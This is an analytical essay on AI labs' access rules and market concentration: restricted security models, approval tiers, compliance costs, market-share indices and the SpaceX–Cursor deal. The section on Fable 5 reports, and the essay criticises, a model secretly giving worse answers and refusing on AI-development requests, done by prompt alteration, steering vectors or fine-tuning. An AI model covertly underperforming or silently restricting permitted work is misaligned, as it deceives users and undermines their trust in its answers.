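Anthropic's commercial terms let a developer build Claude into a product but not resell plain access to it without permission. Subscriptions are more restricted. In January 2026 Anthropic began to block outside coding tools that ran on a user's flat-fee Claude subscription instead of an API key. The reason is lost API revenue. Suppose a programmer pays $200 a month and an outside tool uses tokens that would cost $1,000 through the API. The lab then gives up $800 to support another company's product. But a ban puts the outside tool at a disadvantage, because its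 users have to pay API prices while users of the lab's own coding tool keep the flat fee.

### Selling a product built on a restricted model

Approval for Anthropic's security programme covers only an organisation's work on its own code and systems. To serve customers, the organisation needs separate approval for each product or service, and Anthropic treats three kinds differently.

| What the company sells | Example | Status in December 2026 |
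|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Staff use Claude to test a client's systems and send a report | Open to applicants |
| Constrained product | A scanner that sends customers security patches, with no way to prompt the model | Open to applicants, for defensive work only |
| Unconstrained product | A security assistant that customers can chat with | Not available |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for services and constrained products in about a week. If it meets its targets, a company that makes a scanner could get both approvals in under two weeks. A company that makes a chat assistant can't apply, no matter how careful it is.

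Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the safety reason for this distinction. Someone who can talk to a model directly can try to steer it towards an attack, while someone who receives only a patch has far less opportunity to do so. The safety argument is sound, but applying it excludes products whose value lies in letting the customer ask questions.

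The order in which Anthropic opened access also helped its own product. On 21 August its code scanner, Claude Security, began to run on Mythos 5, and Anthropic was working with selected partners to add the model to their products. In early October Anthropic still wasn't reviewing applications for outside products, so makers of competing scanners who weren't partners waited at least six weeks. The delay affects competitors in the same way even if Anthropic had a reasonable motive, such as testing a risky arrangement on its own product first.

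OpenAI is stricter. Daybreak members may not use Daybreak in customer-facing products, and OpenAI refers companies that want to build them to a separate partner programme. GPT-Rosalind's API is likewise only for internal tools, so a startup could use the model to discover a drug but could not sell other laboratories a research assistant built on it.

Some independent coding tools can still offer restricted models to users who have gone through vetting. Anthropic lets users who hold Defense or Red Team Access link their approval to an outside platform that supports the programme. This suits a tool with professional customers much better than one for the general public.

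### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

Labs also restrict what people may build with the models they sell to the general public. The most disputed case began with Fable 5's system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model on 9 June. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the card that describes limits on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

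Fable 5 would give worse answers to these requests without telling the user, whereas for hacking and biology it switched openly to an older model. Anthropic listed three ways to do this: altering the user's prompt before it reached the model, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small part of the model to be less helpful on these subjects.

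Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few could be large. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, 30% of those organisations' requests would get a weakened answer. The true share is probably lower, because AI developers are likely to send more traffic than the average organisation.

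The protests started within hours, and Anthropic gave way the next day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a spokesperson apologised and said the company would make the limits visible. From that week, Anthropic openly sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and gave developers using the API a reason for each refusal. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms as a result.

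The change addressed the complaint about deception by letting users see when an answer came from Opus. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, before the change, critics feared academics could no longer benchmark the model because they might unknowingly be testing a weakened version. Academics can now at least discard the answers from Opus.

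Critics still object to the limits on access. Willison (2026) wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease can also involve AI development, and argued that concentrating these abilities slows science. Approval for the Cyber Verification Program doesn't lift these limits, because it changes only the cyber safeguards.

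### Safety or competition

Anthropic justified the limits on the grounds that recent models can speed up their own development. If AI can help build better AI, a lab that sells this help to everyone also sells it to developers who take fewer precautions. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that a technical limit would stop the people most willing to break them. Many safety researchers also fear faster AI development, so Anthropic didn't invent the concern to justify the limits.

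Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a startup that develops open models, said in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* that it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody but itself to do AI research. Dean Ball wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert accepted the cyber and biology filters as consistent with Anthropic's principles but thought the AI-development limits did real damage.

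Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI made the most serious objection, that Anthropic continued to use its best model for its own frontier research. The limits would therefore slow everyone else while Anthropic moved ahead. The safety argument could still hold, but keeping the model from outsiders makes the world safer only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers it holds back and its lead doesn't push them to hurry.

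Safety and competition are hard to separate as motives because either could lead Anthropic to impose the same restriction. Anthropic could make the safety explanation more convincing by exempting vetted academics and safety researchers, who threaten its business very little. It could also let outsiders check that its own use of the model meets the standard it sets for others. If it refused academics while exempting commercial partners, the competition explanation would be much more convincing.

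### What it costs to qualify

Identity checks take an applicant little more than an hour and may require buying a security key. The security requirements are a bigger burden. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it controls its staff's devices and network connections, runs background checks, and uses logins that resist phishing. An in-house team must also prove that its employer has a serious security programme, for example by showing a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year.

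Suppose, for illustration, that these measures cost $60,000 a year, mostly for a part-time security engineer and an outside audit.

| | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 30% | 0.6% |
| Profit before compliance, at 20% of revenue | $40,000 | $2 million |
| Profit after compliance | −$20,000 | $1.94 million |

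The same rule applies to both firms, but it turns the small one's profit into a loss. The real gap would be narrower, since a larger firm has more laptops to manage and more people to check. Even if the larger firm paid five times as much, the cost would be only 3% of its revenue.

The labs' subsidies don't close this gap because they cover use of the models, not the audit. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to cheaper Daybreak access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States, and Anthropic is giving $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software. A firm that can't afford the audit still can't spend the credits on a Red Team model.

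### Better rules for access

Labs or governments could make access fairer in several ways, and each has a price.

| Rule | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants can prepare, and can see when a lab treats them unequally | Dishonest applicants learn what to fake |
| Tiers by risk of use | People with low-risk work avoid the heaviest checks | Labs have to judge borderline work and notice when users stray from it |
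| Deadlines for decisions | Small firms can plan a launch | Hurried reviewers may refuse difficult cases |
| Appeals | Applicants can correct mistakes | Reviews take time and may reveal how the checks work |
| Minimum notice of withdrawal | Products survive long enough to switch models | A lab has to go on serving a customer it distrusts |
| Shared verification | Firms prove their identity and security once | One error or stolen identity affects every lab |

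Anthropic's programme already has published criteria, tiers and, for most applicants, a target date. The criteria rely on evidence that a reviewer can check independently, such as public registries, so publishing them gives fraudsters limited help. But the target dates aren't binding, and the Red Team queue has already exceeded its two-week target.

Access tiers can depend on the model or on how it is used. Toh and Jain assign tiers by model. They rate a system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the most worrying rating decides the tier. Anthropic assigns tiers by use, so all three of its tiers use the same Mythos model. Assigning tiers by use admits many more people, because someone who only analyses malware doesn't need the clearance of someone who attacks power grids. It also requires safeguards that can reliably distinguish the two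 kinds of work.

An appeal would be most valuable if someone outside the lab heard it, since the lab may repeat its first mistake or protect the same commercial interest. Toh and Jain compare three kinds of gatekeeper that could decide which tier a system belongs in. Labs are fast but nobody checks them, regulators have authority but are slow, and an independent body, which Toh and Jain prefer, could certify the labs' decisions against published standards. An independent body could be especially practical for appeals, because it would review only the disputed cases and wouldn't delay the rest.

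Requiring minimum notice conflicts most directly with security. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a lab that detects an attack can't wait 60 days. But many withdrawals aren't responses to attacks. A rule could let labs suspend an account immediately for suspected misuse, with a prompt review, but require notice when they withdraw access because of a change in strategy or a dispute with a customer's new owner.

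Shared verification would help small firms most. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, yet a firm has to apply to each separately, and Anthropic's approval doesn't even carry over to the firm's other accounts. If $40,000 of the $60,000 pays for security that every lab would accept, and $20,000 for one lab's own paperwork, qualifying with three labs would cost $100,000 a year. A shared check would bring that back to $60,000, saving a fifth of the small firm's revenue. But a single register would also make it easier to shut a builder out of every lab at once, by clerical error or on the orders of a government that already approves some of the labs' customers.

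## Whether capability concentrates in a few firms

Access rules that are easier for large, established firms to meet could leave AI in fewer hands. People who worry about this may mean any of the following:

- A few labs make nearly all the models.
- A few companies, perhaps the same labs, make nearly all the applications.
- Firms with early access to restricted models pull ahead of firms without it.

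A single acquisition can reduce the number of independent AI products while increasing competition among the top labs. When SpaceX bought Cursor, developers lost a leading independent coding tool, but Anthropic and OpenAI got a stronger competitor.

### Model makers' shares of traffic

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Four equal firms score 2,500, but four firms with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 5,200. In 2023 US antitrust agencies lowered their threshold for a "highly concentrated" market from 2,500 to 1,800.

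The weekly shares of OpenRouter's tokens in *Quantitative Analysis* give these scores for the first and last full weeks of its June 2026 data:

| Vendor | Share, 2–8 June | Squared | Share, 23–29 June | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 835.2 | 22.1% | 488.4 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 364.8 | 17.6% | 309.8 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 185.0 | 10.6% | 112.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 151.3 | 15.1% | 228.0 |
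| MiniMax | 12.0% | 144.0 | 11.3% | 127.7 |
| Google | 10.5% | 110.3 | 7.3% | 53.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 11.6 | 4.5% | 20.3 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0 | 6.7% | 44.9 |
| Total | 99.8% | about 1,802 | 95.2% | about 1,385 |

DeepSeek's smaller share accounts for 347 of the 417 points the index lost. Anthropic's smaller share accounts for only 55, so the withdrawal of Fable 5 can't explain much of the fall, whatever its effect on Anthropic.

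These scores cover only the listed vendors on one marketplace. Small errors in the shares barely change the scores. Correcting the study's zero for Z.ai adds only 3 points, and including the 4.8% missing from the last week would add at most 23.

A bigger problem is that OpenRouter's figures exclude direct purchases from the labs. They also exclude the labs' own consumer products, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out. ChatGPT use in OpenAI's app is not counted, which helps explain OpenAI's 3.4% share.

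### Model makers' shares of spending

Spending is much more concentrated. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 US decision-makers on behalf of Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They asked what share of each company's AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by company size and checked the results against published accounts. They estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give a concentration score of 2,770, and the other 12% could add at most 144. In 2023 Anthropic had 12%, OpenAI 50% and Google 7%, for a score of at least 2,693. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, but there is no clear sign that spending has become less concentrated.

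a16z, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, found OpenAI in first place with about 56% of spending. That share alone gives a score of 3,136. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, the survey covered 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies. Menlo's figures also include startups that build applications, and Anthropic is especially strong in coding. The different samples may explain the different winners, but each investor's survey favours a lab it owns part of, so neither ranking deserves much trust. Both surveys do find high concentration.

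A third series, in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The paper describes the market at the latest figure as moderately concentrated, which is correct by the old threshold but not by the one the agencies adopted in 2023.

Measured concentration differs between tokens and dollars mainly because vendors' prices differ so much. Suppose that in the last week of June, tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cost $3 per million on average and tokens from the five Chinese companies cost $0.50. If these eight vendors were the whole market, the American labs would have 31% of the tokens and 73% of the spending. The index would be about 1,530 for tokens and 2,520 for spending.

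Ramp's corporate-card data show the same effect on a smaller scale. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the labs' frontier models processed 45% of the tokens Ramp customers bought in around September. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that those models received 67.7% of the spending that month and 69.5% in October. The September figures imply that frontier tokens cost about 2.6 times as much as other tokens, on average.

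Cheap models don't seem to draw as many customers away from expensive ones as the price gap would suggest. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This finding compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't predict what would happen if one lab cut its prices.

Most companies also add suppliers instead of replacing them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. In October, 44.8% of the US businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must have paid both labs, which is half of the businesses that paid for AI. Businesses also tend to use open models alongside models from these labs.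 Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses platforms that serve many companies' models as a rough proxy for open models. In June, 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI used such platforms, and 96.4% of those also bought from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The labs' business revenue is concentrated as well. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue in Ramp's data. A typical firm in that group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. A lab therefore has good reason to keep its biggest customers happy when it changes its access rules, but it could lose thousands of small builders with little effect on its revenue.

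### Who makes the open models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured concentration among open models using complete download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face. The records cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025.

Raw download counts are misleading because some software repeatedly fetches the same old model. The researchers counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Their main results also included only downloads from a model's first year. Some of their analyses credited downloads of adapted models to the original model's developer. They then calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all developers and gives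 less weight to the leaders than the index does.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, led thousands of individuals and online groups to publish their own versions. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from 20% to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to rise again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen took 14% of recent downloads, and China's share (17.1%) passed that of the United States (15.8%).

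The largest developer in the recent figures, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community that mostly repackages other people's models to run more efficiently. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would change the market shares considerably.

Longpre and colleagues consider download counts more reliable than OpenRouter's figures for open models, because OpenRouter's selection of models and its user base are limited. But one download can serve a single hobbyist or an app with a million users. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 7,000 times as many. Most downloads are therefore of small models that couldn't replace Claude or GPT in a demanding product. The study is good evidence that many people can publish and adapt small open models, but much weaker evidence about who can supply an alternative to frontier models.

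### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

Concentration among application makers can rise when model makers buy them. SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. The price was about 23 times Cursor's annualised revenue from businesses, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026).

Cursor's trouble began when Anthropic, whose models it relied on, became a competitor. Asplund writes in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 and had overtaken Cursor's revenue by the end of that year. Cursor also had a gross margin of about −20%, meaning each $100 of sales cost it about $120 to serve. It declared an emergency and made training its own model a priority.

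Cursor couldn't get enough chips to do that on a large scale. Money seems to have been less of a problem. Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January, and PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) puts Cursor's valuation in its own fundraising at $50 billion. IDC (2026) calls chip capacity the main factor limiting who can develop frontier models. Cursor also cited chips as the reason for the sale, saying that SpaceX's would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

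Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and Codex. SpaceX also wanted data. It said in its stock market filing that developers' coding requests and design decisions could help improve Grok, according to Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal*. It could also sell Grok to companies that already used Cursor.

No lab had cut off Cursor's access to its models when Cursor agreed to sell. OpenAI gave its notice only after the sale closed, so that restriction can't have caused the takeover. The risk of depending on a competitor still mattered, since Cursor began training its own model after Anthropic entered its market. A lab may therefore push an application maker towards a merger without restricting its access.

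The merger also strengthened a smaller model maker. Kharazian reports that 6.3% of US businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceX's AI division in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian expects a three-way race with OpenAI and Anthropic that will put pressure on their prices.

### Other takeovers, and signs that independents are growing

OpenAI has bought several application developers in coding, personal finance and health, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler, and Google is also expanding through acquisitions. These deals don't always reduce the number of sizable independent competitors. Cognition, which bought what remained of Windsurf, had passed $500 million in revenue by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

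The same article covers 34 leading AI startups with almost $80 billion in combined annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic earned 89% of it, up 4.5 points in six months, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026). The group's total revenue grew by 112% in that time, which implies that the other 32 startups' revenue grew by half, from about $5.8 billion to $8.8 billion. They lost share because OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled.

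The 89% also isn't a share of the application market, because it includes what the two labs earn from selling models to application makers. Some money is therefore counted twice, when a customer pays for an app and again when the app's maker pays the lab.

New companies do better in Menlo's figures for applications alone, where startups received 63% of the $19 billion that businesses spent in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, for example, lost ground to Cursor. Tully and colleagues credit Cursor's support for models from several labs, which let users try new models on the day they came out. This advantage depends on open access, and Cursor lost it for OpenAI's newest models during the autumn dispute. Menlo also counts ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work as applications, so if it classes the labs as startups, part of the 63% belongs to them.

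Ramp (2026) ranks Anthropic first among software companies by growth, followed by two independent apps: Granola, which takes meeting notes, and Wispr Flow, which turns speech into text. Neither sells a coding tool, so neither depends on the market where the labs compete hardest.

There is less evidence on new companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a startup programme, were built around AI. Menlo found that nearly half of venture funding was going to a handful of frontier labs. These figures suggest that founders weren't frightened off, but that investors favoured the labs. Both figures predate the 2026 restrictions, and neither includes founders who gave up an idea because a lab might copy it.

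### Whether early access gives firms a lead

Cybersecurity is the best test because labs restrict this use of their models most. In June, Axios called the labs the industry's "kingmakers" but left open whether firms with access would make discoveries and build products that others couldn't match.

The evidence is strongest for discoveries, such as the thousands of flaws that Project Glasswing's early members found in their first month. No similar group worked equally hard without Mythos, so it's hard to say how much the model contributed. Excluded firms also had useful alternatives. *Quantitative Analysis* mentions a test by the code-security company Semgrep in which the open model GLM-5.2 detected vulnerabilities better than Claude Code. But Claude Code was a product anyone could buy, so the test doesn't show that GLM could match Mythos.

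Finding software flaws doesn't necessarily win customers from a competitor. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who uses it benefits, including staff at security firms that Anthropic turned away. A company that sells security scans has more to gain, because it can advertise a model its competitors can't use.

Anthropic gained the clearest product advantage because its Claude Security scanner had a head start with Mythos 5 over most competing scanners, but nobody appears to have published figures showing that customers switched to it. A commercial advantage for the other early members is plausible but unproven.

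Any advantage may also be brief, since Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants after six months and open models are roughly six months behind in hacking. A short lead can still matter if customers sign long contracts. A firm that signs customers to three-year contracts during a six-month lead keeps them for about two and a half years after its competitors catch up. The lead could also become permanent if the labs gave the same firms early access to each new model.

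### How much comes from access rules

Access rules explain little of the concentration among model makers so far, because three labs already had 88% of companies' model spending in 2025, when anyone could still buy their best public models. Cost is a better explanation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic together burned more than $30 billion a year, most of it on training. SpaceX's AI division earned $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $15.83 billion on equipment and buildings.

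Large labs can also spread these costs over more customers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that a model that costs ten times as much to train sells for only about 2.7 times as much, so a lab with few customers would struggle to recover the difference. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also attribute concentration to scarce data, competition for talent and users' habit of relying on one general-purpose chatbot. Most of these researchers work for Martian, which sells software that sends each request to a suitable model, so they have an interest in a market with many models.

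Access rules could matter more in the future if bans on distillation and limits on AI development like Fable's stop challengers from learning from the leading models. But a rule that delays a challenger by a few months probably matters less than a shortage of chips.

Access decisions have had a larger effect among application makers in a few cases, mainly Windsurf's. Consolidation still usually results from the cost of models, the labs' large customer bases, and the cash or shares they can use to buy companies. Labs could change that by cutting off rivals' access, but most startups have kept theirs. Access rules do, however, directly create a gap between firms with and without early access, so far mainly in cybersecurity and parts of biology.

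### Data that would separate the causes

A researcher could compare fields affected by the restrictions with similar unaffected fields. Suppose independent companies' share of revenue fell by 10 percentage points in security software after April 2026, and by 7 points in legal and accounting software, where developers kept access to the leading models. Training costs and the labs' marketing would affect all these fields, so access rules might account for the 3-point difference. The estimate would be wrong if the labs also launched better security products of their own, so the researcher would need the dates of those launches.

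To make this comparison, researchers would need monthly revenue by field, split between the labs' own applications and independent ones, and what each independent company paid for models. Card data from firms such as Ramp could supply some of this. Records of startups that closed or were acquired would also help if founders said whether they had run out of money, lost access to a model or lost customers to a lab. Founders who sold to a lab may not answer candidly.

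Measuring the value of early access requires the labs' application records. Because of delays in Anthropic's queue for Red Team Access, equally qualified firms may have started weeks apart. Researchers could compare the flaws these firms found, the products they launched and the contracts they won during the gap. Comparing accepted firms with rejected ones would be less reliable, because the accepted firms were probably stronger to begin with.
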